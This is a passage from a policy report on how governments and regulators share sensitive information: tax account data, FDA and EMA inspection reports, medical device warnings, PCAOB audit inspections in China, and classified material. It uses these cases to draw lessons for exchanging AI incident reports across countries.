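A large network could still fail to reduce tax evasion. The best-known attempt to measure the standard's effect, summarised in the EU Tax Observatory's *Tax evasion by individuals*, compares bank deposits before and after the standard arrived. The researchers used figures on cross-border deposits for 2014 to 2017 from the Bank for International Settlements. They compared the change in tax havens with the change in other countries, where the new reporting should not have driven money away. In this method, called difference-in-differences, any extra fall in the havens is the effect of the standard if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel.

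Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020) estimated in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* that the standard reduced cross-border deposits in tax havens by 11.5%. In the first version of the study (2018), they estimated a reduction of 11.9%.

The data in that first version ended in the third quarter of 2017, just as the earliest exchanges were taking place. The estimate therefore mostly reflects how depositors reacted once banks began collecting their details. It cannot show what tax authorities later did with the information they received. It also covers only deposits, not shares or property.

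Relocation can also distort the estimate. Suppose the havens and the comparison countries each hold deposits of 100, and savers move 5 from the havens to the comparison countries to escape reporting. Deposits fall by 5% in the havens and rise by 5% in the comparison countries, so the method records an effect of 10 percentage points even though no one has declared any income. Casi and colleagues did find signs of relocation, with the United States emerging as an attractive place for cross-border deposits.

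The EU Tax Observatory's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026) reviewed ten years of the standard and concluded that it had significantly reduced the scope for cross-border evasion but still had some shortcomings. Part of the evidence came from Denmark, where the Observatory's researchers had worked. Results from one rich country may not hold in places whose tax authorities have fewer staff to follow up the data.

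Revenue figures are less useful as evidence. The OECD reports that governments have identified at least €135 billion in additional tax, interest and penalties since 2009. That total covers years before automatic exchange began and includes money from information sent on request, voluntary disclosure programmes and offshore investigations.

National laws may leave further gaps. *A Call to Action* (Spengel, Casi and colleagues, 2019) compared the laws that 41 countries had passed to apply the standard, looking for departures from the OECD's model that might weaken the standard. It recommended that countries make their rules more alike.

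### The United States outside the network

The United States has never committed to the Common Reporting Standard. It obtains data on its taxpayers' foreign accounts through agreements with other governments under the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act. Exchanges under that law began in 2015, and the OECD borrowed many features of the American system when it designed the Common Reporting Standard.

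The United States receives more information under its agreements than it provides. In one common version, it acknowledges the need for equivalent levels of exchange and promises to pursue the necessary regulations and support the necessary legislation. Until exchange is equivalent, the standard no longer covers money that a saver moves from a Swiss bank to an American one. The saver's home tax authority may still receive some information from the United States, but not the full report that Switzerland would have sent.

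The Forum reports that 97% of jurisdictions have delivered on their commitment to exchange. That figure does not reflect this gap, because the United States never made the commitment and so does not count as a failure.

Spengel and colleagues called for international pressure on the United States to join. Letting countries choose their partners creates very little pressure, because being left off a list hurts a country only if it wants the data, and the United States already gets what it needs another way. A framework for AI incident reports would face a similar problem if the United States stayed out, because many of the largest developers are American and would report first to authorities there. The other members could share everything they held and still miss many of the most important reports.

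## How medicine and medical device regulators share safety reports

Tax authorities send each other the same kind of file every year, but medicine regulators more often share one record at a time, such as an inspector's report on a factory, and decide in each case whether to send it. These records resemble AI incident reports more closely than bank data does, because they describe a danger that may already exist in another country and often contain technical details that the company wants to keep from competitors.

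### The US rule on foreign officials

Under section 20.89 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats a foreign official by default like any other member of the public. Under another FDA rule, a record that the agency gives to one outsider normally becomes available to everyone. Section 20.89 sets out exceptions that let the FDA give a file to a foreign regulator without having to publish it.

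To receive confidential commercial information from FDA, a foreign agency must first provide a written statement establishing its authority to protect it from public disclosure. The agency must also promise in writing not to disclose the information without written permission from the company or written confirmation from FDA that it is no longer confidential.

An FDA official must then find a ground for the disclosure, such as the company's written consent. Another ground is that disclosure would serve public health because the foreign government has information about an investigation or about a product's safety, efficacy or quality. A third covers disclosure to foreign scientists who visit FDA for a joint review or long-term training. On the public-health ground, FDA can share the data without the company's consent, which competition authorities in most countries still have to request.

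FDA uses the term "confidentiality commitment" for the foreign agency's statement and promise. According to FDA's *International Arrangements*, a commitment must be in place before FDA shares non-public information with a counterpart, but it never requires either side to share anything. It only removes a legal obstacle to sharing, unlike an active relationship under the tax agreements.

Each commitment also has its own scope. FDA's *Confidentiality Commitments*, a list archived in February 2022, shows two documents for Australia dated 10 December 2020, one for drugs and one for food and animal products. Senior staff named in FDA's *Disclosure of Non-Public Information to Foreign Government Officials* (2020) decide what to send within each commitment's scope.

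### Why trade secrets need a separate permission

FDA cannot use the public-health ground to share trade secrets about how a company makes its product, because section 301(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act prohibits disclosing them and an agency cannot override a statute by regulation. Section 20.89 allows FDA to share these secrets only if the company that submitted them agrees in writing, or if a visiting scientist needs them for the joint work. The scientist must sign a confidentiality commitment and have no disqualifying financial interest in the industry, and FDA keeps physical control of the material.

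This restriction caused particular trouble for factory inspections, because an inspector's report describes the manufacturing process to explain what is wrong with it. The EU and the US had exchanged confidential information since 2003, but FDA removed the trade secrets from its inspection reports before sending them, as the European Medicines Agency (EMA) explained in Pink Sheet's *EU, US Commit To Sharing Full Inspection Reports*. EMA, which coordinates medicine regulation across the EU, uses inspection findings from trusted authorities to decide which factories need a visit, and the missing passages made that decision harder.

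### The 2017 commitment with the European Union

EMA's *Strengthening EU-US cooperation in medicine inspections* (2017) announced on 23 August that FDA could now share full reports with EMA and the European Commission. The legal basis was section 708(c) of the same Act, which lets FDA give foreign governments certain types of trade secret in limited circumstances. FDA's commissioner certified that EMA and the Commission's health department had the authority and a "demonstrated ability" to protect such information. The two bodies can request this information, and FDA decides whether to provide it.

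The commitment extends beyond inspections to non-public information about human and animal medicines, before and after they reach the market. The parties expected that this might include personal data, law enforcement records and "designated national security information", although the text has no separate rules for handling the last.

In its half of the commitment, FDA states that it will not publish information it receives unless the owner of the information or the person it concerns authorises this in writing, or its European partners state that the information is no longer confidential. The European half, also published by FDA, is weaker because EU law gives the public a right of access to official documents. EMA and the Commission promise to rely in good faith on the exceptions in that law when someone requests an FDA document. They can withhold the document only where an exception applies,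 and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the exceptions mean.

If an EU court or parliamentary inquiry seeks FDA's information, the European bodies will tell FDA promptly, provided this does not harm the proceedings. They must also tell FDA if a change in EU law affects their ability to keep their promises. They agree to use trade secrets about a factory inspection only for civil and administrative regulation.

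These commitments are not legally binding between the parties, but the text states that publishing the other side's information could seriously jeopardise future cooperation. A regulator that breaks them therefore risks losing access to future information, which may worry it more than a lawsuit would.

### Passing reports to national inspectors

National authorities inspect factories in the EU, so they had the most use for FDA's reports. But under the 2017 text, EMA and the Commission may pass trade secrets only to national authorities that have concluded their own arrangement with FDA, and they must keep FDA informed when they do. Until an authority had such an arrangement, EMA could continue to send it other non-public information under an existing agreement.

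According to Brennan (2017), in *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information*, FDA stated that it would have to sign a similar commitment with each EU country before sharing unredacted reports with that country's inspectors, and that it planned to use the EMA text as a template. FDA's commitment with Lithuania's medicines agency is one example. FDA chose to deal with EU members one by one when trade secrets were involved, even though the EU has common medicines law and a central agency.

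### What changed for factory inspections

The commitment supported a mutual recognition agreement, under which the EU and the US rely on each other's inspections of factories in their own territories. It began to operate on 1 November 2017. Before relying on a national inspectorate, FDA observed an EU audit of it and then made its own assessment. According to EMA's *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase*, FDA reviewed the country's conflict-of-interest policies, sample inspection reports, training records and many of its operating procedures. These checks served the same purpose for inspections as the Global Forum's peer review does for tax data, except that each country had to satisfy FDA itself.

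FDA now often uses European inspection reports. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that FDA used them in place of about 100 of its own inspections in fiscal year 2019 and almost 200 in fiscal year 2023. Use fell between those years because all regulators inspected less during the COVID-19 pandemic. The trade publication RAPS reports 44 inspections under mutual recognition agreements in 2022, 190 in 2023 and 198 in 2024.

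FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* for fiscal year 2025 counted 393 recognised inspections, 368 in the EU and 25 in the UK. This may not be a true doubling of the earlier figures, because the new total includes veterinary medicines and biological products and the earlier ones may not. It is still well above the 227 inspections of drug and device factories that FDA itself carried out in the EU that year.

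These figures are better evidence for mutual recognition than for the sharing of trade secrets. They count FDA's use of European reports, while the main change in 2017 let FDA send full reports to European regulators.

The agreement was meant to free inspectors for riskier factories elsewhere. Citeline's *Inspection Data Reveals US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement's Impact On China and India* reported that US and EU inspectors were already turning their attention to China and India before the agreement took full effect. But the two sides have shared less of the inspection work there. According to GAO, FDA used European inspections in place of its own in countries such as India and China about 30 times in fiscal year 2021 and fewer than five times in fiscal year 2023. FDA's own report shows that the agency recognised no European inspections in either country in 2025.

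A foreign report can also lack information FDA needs. The European inspector may have looked at a different part of the factory's work, or the product may be one, such as sunscreen, that FDA regulates as a drug but Europe treats as a cosmetic. FDA can ask a European regulator to inspect on its behalf, but some of these requests are not fulfilled in time. Reports from regulators outside the mutual recognition agreements take more effort because FDA must assess each one separately. One such report was three pages long and had too little detail to be useful.

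On 1 October 2025, EMA announced that EU regulators could also choose to rely on FDA inspections of factories outside the United States when they assess human medicines, according to GaBI Online's *EU accepts results from FDA GMP inspections for sites outside the US* (2026). The US mutual recognition agreements still do not cover medical devices.

### The device regulators' exchange

For devices, regulators have a shared warning system instead. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national and regional regulators, runs an exchange of National Competent Authority Reports, in which one authority tells others about a possible danger from a device. An earlier body set up the exchange in 1999. According to *National Competent Authority Report Exchange Programme* (Hansson, 2017), a 2012 review found uneven participation, confidentiality restrictions, and problems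 with the timing and detail of reports. IMDRF relaunched the exchange with a pilot in October 2015, using clearer criteria, a new form and stricter confidentiality rules.

The current rules are in IMDRF's *Medical Devices* (2025). Only regulators on the Forum's management committee may join the exchange, and they must first study training material on the exchange, its definitions and its confidentiality rules. "Where possible", they should also have confidentiality arrangements with the other participants and with the secretariat, which rotates among regulators every three to five years. The listed participants are the European Commission and 26 countries. China and Singapore have joined since 2017. Pugh and Loh (2026) list Russia, South Korea and Switzerland as members of the Forum, but these countries are not on the list of participants.

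The exchange is for concerns that have not yet led to a recall or another corrective action by the manufacturer. An authority can send a report for any of these reasons:

- A device has caused death or serious injury, or could do so if an event recurred, and the result is or is highly likely to be an unanticipated serious threat to public health.
- National data show that a problem is significantly more frequent than in the manufacturer's records or with similar devices, and the problem poses a serious threat to public health.
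- The authority wants to share or request information about a serious threat that may affect other countries, including one that arises from major weaknesses in a manufacturer's quality controls.

A single incident does not normally qualify unless it has clear implications for public health. The rules define a serious injury as one that threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs medical treatment to prevent permanent damage. An event is "unanticipated" if the manufacturer's risk analysis during design did not include the condition that led to it.

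### What a report contains and who receives it

The form has 28 numbered fields, and authorities complete it in English. They identify the device by its trade name, model, batch or serial number and, where relevant, software version, and name the manufacturer. They then describe what happened, what the manufacturer and regulators have done, and whether the investigation is complete. The sender can add questions and a deadline for answers, and may show the manufacturer a draft to check the technical details. No report may contain data that could identify a patient.

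The sender chooses between two channels for each report:

| | Confidential | Non-confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | Participants that have a confidentiality arrangement with the sender | All participants |
| Who circulates it | The sender | The secretariat |
| How the sender summarises the replies | In general terms, without revealing who gave which answer | In a table that lists the answers by country |
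| Whether recipients may publish it | Only with the sender's explicit permission | Only with the sender's explicit permission |

A "non-confidential" report is open to the other regulators but not to the public. The sender can mark particular facts for release, but the completed form stays private whether or not the report is confidential. If the sender of a confidential report has no arrangement with the secretariat, it gives the secretariat only anonymised details, such as the type of device, for its statistics.

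As in the tax agreements, access to the most sensitive information depends on arrangements between pairs of authorities. But authorities have to conclude these confidentiality arrangements separately from the device exchange, and a new participant that has none can receive only the non-confidential reports.

Recipients may use a report to assess the risk, but they need the sender's agreement before contacting the manufacturer. This extends originator control, the rule that a recipient may not pass information on without the consent of the body that produced it. The restriction protects the sender's unfinished investigation, but it may delay action in a country where patients are using the same device. If an authority takes enforcement measures against the manufacturer over a critical threat, it should tell all participants through the secretariat, even when the original report was confidential.

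### How much the regulators exchange

Authorities issued only 16 reports in four months of the pilot (IMDRF, 2016). All participants found the exchange useful, but too few had confidentiality arrangements with one another, which restricted what they could send. According to an IMDRF progress report, authorities had issued 26 reports by September 2016. Eight of these, all from the pilot, did not meet the exchange's requirements.

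Non-EU countries marked their reports confidential much more often than EU countries did. They sent 56% of the valid reports and marked 80% of their own confidential, while 56% of all valid reports were confidential. With 18 valid reports, these percentages imply that non-EU countries marked eight of their ten reports confidential and EU countries marked two of their eight.

A year later the total had reached 38 reports issued and 29 exchanged, as Hansson told the Forum. That is 11 more valid reports in about 12 months. The low number is hard to interpret because the rules exclude most single incidents and any problem that has already led to a recall. Authorities may be sending only important warnings, or they may be holding some back.

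Hansson's evaluation found that current participants were largely satisfied, but it gave no figures for how quickly warnings arrived or how often recipients acted on them. The 2025 rules still set no time limit for a first report and direct participants only to answer requests by the sender's deadline. They keep the exchange on ordinary email and mention a more secure system as something to explore later.

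The evaluation also recommended giving authorities outside the exchange easier access to recall information once a member had published it. Access to the reports themselves has remained restricted. Al-Faruque (2025), in *IMDRF guidance details when regulators should share postmarket surveillance reports*, noted that only regulators on the management committee could use the system.

### From a warning to action abroad

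The forms are private, so outsiders cannot follow a particular device report between authorities, but one of IMDRF's examples shows how the process is meant to work. A manufacturer discovers that its HIV test can miss infections. Hospitals around the world use the test, in some places to screen donated blood. The first authority to learn of the problem fills in the form and sends it through one of the two channels. Another authority can then check whether its own hospitals use the test and ask the sender for permission to contact the manufacturer.

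Harm from contaminated liquid medicines in other countries led FDA to act in the United States. According to GAO, cough syrups and other medicines containing the toxic chemicals diethylene glycol or ethylene glycol were associated with more than 300 deaths outside the United States in 2022 and 2023, mostly of children under five. By the end of September 2023, FDA had sent about 170 requests for records to find out whether drug manufacturers were testing for diethylene glycol. A 2012 law let it demand these records without first sending an inspector. When manufacturers failed to reply or gave inadequate answers, FDA issued warning letters and used import alerts to notify its staff that they had grounds to detain the companies' products at the border.

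GAO's summary gives only the years of the warnings, so it doesn't show how quickly the news reached FDA. It also doesn't show whether the news came through a confidential channel. It does show that a regulator may need little information to begin its own inquiry. Once FDA knew which chemicals had contaminated which kind of medicine, it could use its legal powers to ask manufacturers for the rest. A regulator without those powers would have needed a much fuller report from abroad.

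### What common definitions make possible

Regulators can use each other's warnings more easily when they describe harm in the same terms. The Forum maintains a coded vocabulary for adverse events, which are injuries and malfunctions linked to devices, and authorities can attach a standard data file on individual incidents to their reports. A regulator that receives a report can then search its own records for the same problem without translating each description. According to Pugh and Loh, the vocabulary was among the Forum's most widely adopted guidance in a September 2026 implementation report.

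The Forum works continuously to keep the terms common. For its 2026 update, it received 380 requests for changes and accepted 128 (IMDRF, 2026). It also matched the upper two levels of one of its code lists to MedDRA, the dictionary that medicine regulators use for side effects. In February it published guidance to help manufacturers and healthcare providers choose the right terms. An exchange of AI incident reports would need an equivalent common format. Without one, authorities could count the same failure differently or miss that two reports described the same problem.

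Even with common definitions, regulators do not have access to all the information behind a warning. They can tell each other which device failed, how it failed and what injuries followed, but they do not share the patient's identity. Confidential reports go only to participants that have an arrangement with the sender. For medicines, FDA decides case by case whether to share a manufacturing secret, even with a partner it has certified.

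## How Chinese secrecy law blocked US audit inspections until 2022

FDA had to find a way around a US law before it could send trade secrets to European inspectors. Foreign law kept another US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), from records it needed. The PCAOB inspects the auditors of companies that trade on US stock exchanges. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities prevented it from fully inspecting auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong. They relied partly on China's state secrets law, which serves much the same purpose as classification rules in Western countries.

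### What the board inspects

Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting scandals at the US companies Enron and WorldCom. Foreign companies that sell shares in the United States often have auditors abroad, so Congress gave the board power over those auditors as well. The board now inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions.

In an inspection, the board chooses an accounting firm, picks some of its audits and reads the working papers, which record what the auditor tested, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. A company's published accounts cannot show whether the auditor did its job. For example, if an auditor accepted the sales figures without checking any invoices, only the working papers would reveal it.

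When a company does most of its business in China, its auditor and the audit working papers are often there too. In the 13 months to September 2021, 15 firms headquartered in mainland China and Hong Kong signed audit reports for 191 public companies, according to the PCAOB. Those companies had a combined market value of about $1.9 trillion.

### How the two countries' laws conflicted

US law requires foreign accounting firms to produce their working papers when the PCAOB or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigates. But according to the National Law Review, firms in China were reluctant to give documents to regulators outside the country because they risked prosecution under China's State Secrets Law.

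The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the country's stock market regulator, also issued rules in 2009 that limited US regulators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). Under Chinese rules, Chinese authorities were also to carry out most on-site inspections, and foreign regulators were to rely on the results. The US regulators complained that accounting firms needed Chinese approval before sending data abroad.

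China disputed that it was blocking inspections. In an interview with Caixin Global (2020), the CSRC's chairman, Yi Huiman, argued that working papers could go abroad if they went through regulators and met security and confidentiality rules. He described joint inspections as common international practice. The CSRC later stated that working papers do not generally contain state secrets. If so, secrecy law gave China a reason to control how the papers left the country, but not to withhold most of them.

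### Why the 2013 memorandum was not enough

In May 2013 the PCAOB announced a memorandum of understanding with the Chinese authorities on enforcement cooperation. The memorandum provided for help with particular cases of suspected violations, but it did not let the board conduct routine inspections as it did elsewhere, choosing audits to check without needing to suspect a violation.

US regulators did obtain some documents. In July 2013 the CSRC said it was preparing to hand over one company's audit papers, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2013). The two sides added a pilot agreement on inspections in 2016. Under the pilot, the CSRC helped the PCAOB review one mainland firm's quality controls and the working papers of three companies, according to the South China Morning Post (*China's securities regulator signals willingness to work with US over audit inspections*).

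By April 2020 the CSRC had given the PCAOB audit papers for 14 companies, according to Hogan Lovells' *New audit agreement reached by China and U.S.* This showed that papers could leave China lawfully, but 14 was far fewer than the 191 companies whose audits the board needed to be able to check in 2021.

### The threat of delisting

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law on 18 December 2020, put pressure on companies instead of their auditors. Each year the PCAOB had to determine whether a foreign authority's position prevented it from inspecting or investigating audit firms "completely". If so, the SEC had to identify the companies that used those firms. Under the original Act, the SEC would ban trading in a company's shares after identifying it for three consecutive years.

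The board made its first determinations against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021. By the end of August 2022, the SEC had conclusively identified more than 160 companies based in China, which could have lost their US listings in 2024, according to Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight*. The Senate had passed a bill in June 2021 to cut the three years to two.

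Chinese policy began to change before the two sides reached an agreement. In April 2022, the month after the PCAOB opened three investigations of mainland and Hong Kong firms, the CSRC began to help with the PCAOB's requests for documents. It also published draft secrecy rules that month, which dropped the requirement for mainly Chinese-led inspections.

### The Statement of Protocol

On 26 August 2022, the PCAOB signed a Statement of Protocol with the CSRC and China's Ministry of Finance. Two further agreements, one on inspections and one on investigations, accompany it. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) called the protocol the most detailed and prescriptive agreement the board had ever reached with China.

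The governments did not publish the text, so outsiders have had to work from each side's description. The American and Chinese accounts differ in emphasis on almost every point:

| Subject | US account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of firms and audits | The PCAOB decides alone, without consulting Chinese authorities | The two sides plan inspections after communication and coordination |
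| Working papers | Inspectors see complete papers, and no one may redact or withhold anything | The PCAOB obtains the papers through the Chinese regulator |
| Interviews | The PCAOB questions witnesses directly and makes its own transcripts | Chinese authorities take part and assist |
| Sensitive data | Inspectors view a limited set of restricted data under a "view only" procedure, and the PCAOB can retain what it needs | Special procedures apply to the handling and use of the data |
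| Onward disclosure | The PCAOB may pass information to the SEC in the normal course | The CSRC did not say whether any approval is needed |

Most of these accounts are compatible. The board can choose an audit by itself and then discuss dates and logistics with the CSRC. It can question a witness directly while a Chinese official sits in the room, though the official's presence might make the witness more careful. The papers can pass through the CSRC and still be complete if the CSRC removes nothing.

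The treatment of sensitive data is harder to assess. Restricted data includes information that identifies individuals, and the "view only" procedure lets inspectors read it without automatically receiving a copy. Hogan Lovells pointed out that the CSRC had not explained its special measures, including whether the data would first need a government security assessment. It is also unclear how the American promise of "no loopholes and no exceptions" fits with China's description of the duty to help, which China Justice Observer summarised as assistance "to the fullest extent permitted by applicable laws". That wording would seem to leave room for a refusal based on secrecy law.

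A company can also keep secrets out of the audit working papers. The CSRC's draft rules made companies responsible for the security of what they give their auditors, and Hogan Lovells concluded that some restricted data might therefore never reach the accounting firm. Inspectors would then not see that data even if they had the right to read the whole file. AI incident reports could have the same gap if a developer left out classified details before filing.

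### The first inspections

The PCAOB then tested the agreement by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November 2022, according to its *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the results. They inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen from mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong.

The staff reviewed eight audits of the types to which China had previously refused access, including audits of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries. The board began with five and later added two, one at each firm, in which another firm had signed the main audit report. It added the eighth after one of the firms disclosed new information on the first day of field work. These late additions would have made it harder for a host to steer the inspectors towards safe files.

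PCAOB inspectors read thousands of pages in Hong Kong, and the Chinese authorities transferred two batches of documents on time. The CSRC also arranged for witnesses to testify on the dates the PCAOB had proposed. According to the PCAOB, the Chinese side did not withhold or redact any information.

Mondo Visione's *China Securities Regulatory Commission Officials Answered Reporter Question* (2022) reproduces the CSRC's statement that it had given "proper treatment" to certain data, such as personal information. This may simply refer to the "view only" procedure, but the public cannot check.

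The inspectors found many potential deficiencies in the audits. The board considered their type and number consistent with what it had found in its first inspections in other countries. These findings were preliminary because the board had not yet finished its reports.

On 15 December 2022, the board voted to withdraw its 2021 determinations, which reset the delisting clock (Orrick, 2022). The decision removed the immediate risk of delisting for around 200 Chinese companies, according to *Chinese firms avert delisting as U.S. audit watchdog gets full inspection access* (Prentice, Xie and Heavey, 2022). In a statement published by CCH (2022), the SEC's chair agreed that China had kept to the protocol "at least in 2022".

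The board based its decision on eight audits at two firms, and it was judging an agreement it had negotiated itself. But it had deliberately chosen difficult cases, and it can make a new determination at any time if China obstructs its work.

### Access in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, during the board's fourth year of inspections, its acting chair, George Botic, told a US–China symposium that it had made critical findings at every firm it had inspected in China and Hong Kong (PCAOB, *Financial Statement Auditors*). The board had also settled disciplinary cases against firms there. A firm with weak quality controls has 12 months to correct them.

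Botic also raised a newer concern about the roughly 70 mainland Chinese companies that had first sold shares in the United States that year, most of which used auditors outside China. He promised to scrutinize these audits closely. The protocol covers audit firms headquartered in mainland China and Hong Kong, so it may matter less for the newest listings than for older ones.

In October 2026 Demetrios Logothetis became the first chairman of the board to visit mainland China. During the four-day visit he watched inspections in Shanghai and met the CSRC's chairman and a vice minister of finance in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). The board did its 2022 fieldwork in Hong Kong, so the work in Shanghai suggests that the arrangement has become more settled. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that the US side would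 not lower its inspection standards in China and that cooperation still depended on complete access.

### Did procedure or pressure open the files?

The CSRC attributes the result to the two sides finding a practical procedure that satisfied the laws of both countries. The protocol partly supports this account. China could route documents through its own regulator, send an official to interviews and require special handling for personal data, while the PCAOB still saw the papers it asked for. Many of the PCAOB's agreements with other countries also contain data protection conditions, so China's request had precedent.

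The record before 2020 suggests that procedure alone did not block inspections. The two regulators had signed a memorandum in 2013 and begun a pilot in 2016, and the CSRC had already found lawful ways to send papers abroad, yet the board could not inspect as US law required. China's concession in 2022 also went beyond procedure, since its existing rules called for Chinese officials to lead most inspections.

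Erica Williams, then chair of the PCAOB, said that the access "was only possible because of the leverage Congress created" (PCAOB (2022)). Although the PCAOB depends on Congress and has reason to flatter it, the timing supports her claim. More than a decade of negotiation had produced 14 sets of papers, but within two years of the Act, with the first trading bans possible in 2024, China had accepted inspections of the audits it had most wanted to protect.

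China may also have found it easier to concede because it had less to hide by the time it signed. WilmerHale's *Three Reasons the PCAOB's Agreement With China May Not Have Changed the Landscape* (2022) noted that the companies with the most sensitive data had already chosen to leave US exchanges, and Alibaba was planning a primary listing in Hong Kong. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the PCAOB can inspect past audits of companies that have left, and its first sample included state-owned enterprises. The departures do show that a threat to market access can drive companies out of a market as well as give regulators access to their audit records.

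The evidence is stronger for pressure than for procedure, but that does not make procedure unimportant. Procedures without a serious threat achieved little over several years. Nobody has tried the threat without a procedure, but China would then have had to choose between openly abandoning its secrecy rules and letting its companies lose their listings. The protocol let China provide the audit papers while maintaining that it had followed its own law.

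Few regulators could repeat this, because the United States had a stock market that Chinese companies wanted to use and a law that made excluding them nearly automatic. A government that wanted AI incident reports from a reluctant country would need something comparable to withhold, which an opt-in agreement does not provide.

The threat of delisting also works only if China can remove it by cooperating. In July 2026 two senior Republican lawmakers asked the SEC to restrict companies the US government had linked to China's military, and cited the 2020 Act as one of the powers it might use, according to The Tribune's *US lawmakers seek curbs on Chinese companies trading in American markets*. If Chinese companies could lose their listings even while inspectors had full access to their audits, China would have less reason to keep providing that access.

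## How governments exchange classified information

China cited its state secrets law when it restricted access to audit papers, and the United States, the UK and the EU also have rules that can keep safety records from foreign regulators. Once a government classifies a record, the decision to share it is largely up to security officials, who may work for a different agency from the regulator that holds it.

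The main US rules for classified information are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), although a separate law governs nuclear weapons data. The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states meet, sets the rules for documents it holds in its *Council Decision on the security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2013). It is separate from the Council of Europe, which opened the tax convention for signature.

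### Who may classify, and on what test

Under the US order, only the president, the vice president, officials the president has designated, and others to whom they have delegated the power in writing may classify information for the first time. The information must belong to the government, be under its control, or have been produced by or for it. It must also fall into one of eight categories, such as intelligence sources, foreign relations, or the vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify the information, the official must leave it unclassified.

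The level depends on how much harm disclosure could do. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, set out the levels in the US, the EU and the UK, which correspond roughly as follows:

| Expected harm | United States | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally grave | Top Secret | EU Top Secret | Top Secret |
| Serious | Secret | EU Secret | Secret |
| Some damage | Confidential | EU Confidential | No level of this name |
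| Disadvantage only | None | EU Restricted | Official, with "Sensitive" added where needed |

Information about AI can also qualify as classified. Pistillo and Stix argue that governments could classify findings about a model's dangerous capabilities. In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to develop a classified benchmark for models' hacking abilities. Hickok (2026) writes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

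Most classification decisions, however, involve no new judgement about harm. Anyone who quotes or summarises classified material must copy its marking to the new document, and needs no special authority to do so. In 2017, US agencies reported 49 million of these derivative decisions, more than 800 for each of the 58,501 original ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. A single mistaken marking can therefore spread to many documents.

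### Clearance and need to know

To read classified information in the United States, a person must have a clearance (a favourable decision on eligibility), sign a nondisclosure agreement, and have a "need to know", which means needing that particular information for an authorised government task. A senior official with a Top Secret clearance therefore has no general right to read Top Secret files.

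The EU also requires a need to know and a briefing on security duties, but it requires clearance only for documents classified EU Confidential or higher. Officials without clearance can read documents at the lowest level, EU Restricted, if they meet the other two conditions. This makes EU Restricted the most useful level for regulators, whose staff may have little other reason to hold a clearance.

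Confidential is the lowest level of classification in the United States. Federal agencies mark sensitive material below that level as "controlled unclassified information". President Obama's administration created this category to replace dozens of inconsistent agency markings, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*.

### Originator control and foreign information

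Under the EU rules, nobody may lower or remove a document's classification without the prior written consent of the body that produced it. The Council must also obtain that body's written consent before releasing the document to a country outside the EU.

US agencies have more freedom with each other's information. One agency can pass another's classified information to a third agency unless the originator has marked it as needing permission. To send it to a foreign government, an agency needs the originator's consent or some other authority, such as a statute or a direction from the president.

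When a foreign government provides information in confidence, the US order presumes that disclosing it without authorisation would damage national security, even if the sender never classified it. A foreign regulator's ordinary confidential report could therefore become classified after a US agency receives it.

The receiving agency must protect the report at least as well as the sender requires. If lighter protection meets that standard, the agency can let people with a need to know read the report even if they have no clearance. A foreign regulator that wants its American counterpart's staff to use a report should therefore ask for no more protection than necessary.

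### When harmless items become sensitive together

Officials can also classify a collection of items that are individually unclassified. The US order allows this if the collection reveals a connection that the separate items do not, and disclosing that connection would meet the usual test of harm. For example, several water utilities might each publish the name of the software that controls their pumps. An attacker with a complete national list could see how many cities a single flaw could affect.

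The EU rule on this point concerns documents that are already classified, which may need a higher level when someone puts them together.

Classification by compilation is awkward for a regulator that shares records one at a time. Each report may be harmless when sent, but the foreign authority could eventually hold a collection that the sender would have classified. A yearly bulk transfer like the one between tax authorities would raise this problem immediately, and sharing registers of large computing centres might too.

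### Security of information agreements

Before the EU exchanges classified information with another country, it normally concludes a security of information agreement, which sets the rules for protecting what each side receives. These agreements are opt-in and bilateral, but no framework agreement links them, so the EU negotiates each one separately.

The EU and the UK concluded their agreement on exchanging classified information alongside their 2020 trade deal. The Council of the European Union specifies what such an agreement must contain and how the EU decides what to release under it. Suppose a Council paper marked EU Confidential describes a weakness in European payment systems, and British officials ask to see it.

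The UK has no Confidential level, so the two sides first need to know how it should protect the paper. The agreement must ensure protection at least as strict as the Council's. The UK's Official level is for information that could cause no more than moderate damage if leaked, so Secret would be the safer match.

The Council then decides whether to release this particular paper. It considers the paper's content, whether the British officials need to know it, and how much releasing it would benefit the EU. If a member state wrote the paper, that state must consent in writing, so it can block the transfer.

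If the UK received the paper, it would need consent again before showing it to the United States, because the UK must apply standards at least as strict as the Council's. Tax authorities work under a similar rule.

The EU also arranges assessment visits to check whether a partner's security measures work in practice. The Global Forum's reviewers make similar checks for tax authorities, but their findings serve every member of the network, while other governments learn the results of an EU visit only if the EU shares them.

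The agreement does not entitle the UK to any document, because the Council decides on each release separately. Two governments could keep a security agreement in force for decades without exchanging anything. The lack of entitlement makes the agreement more like the FDA's confidentiality commitments than an active tax relationship.

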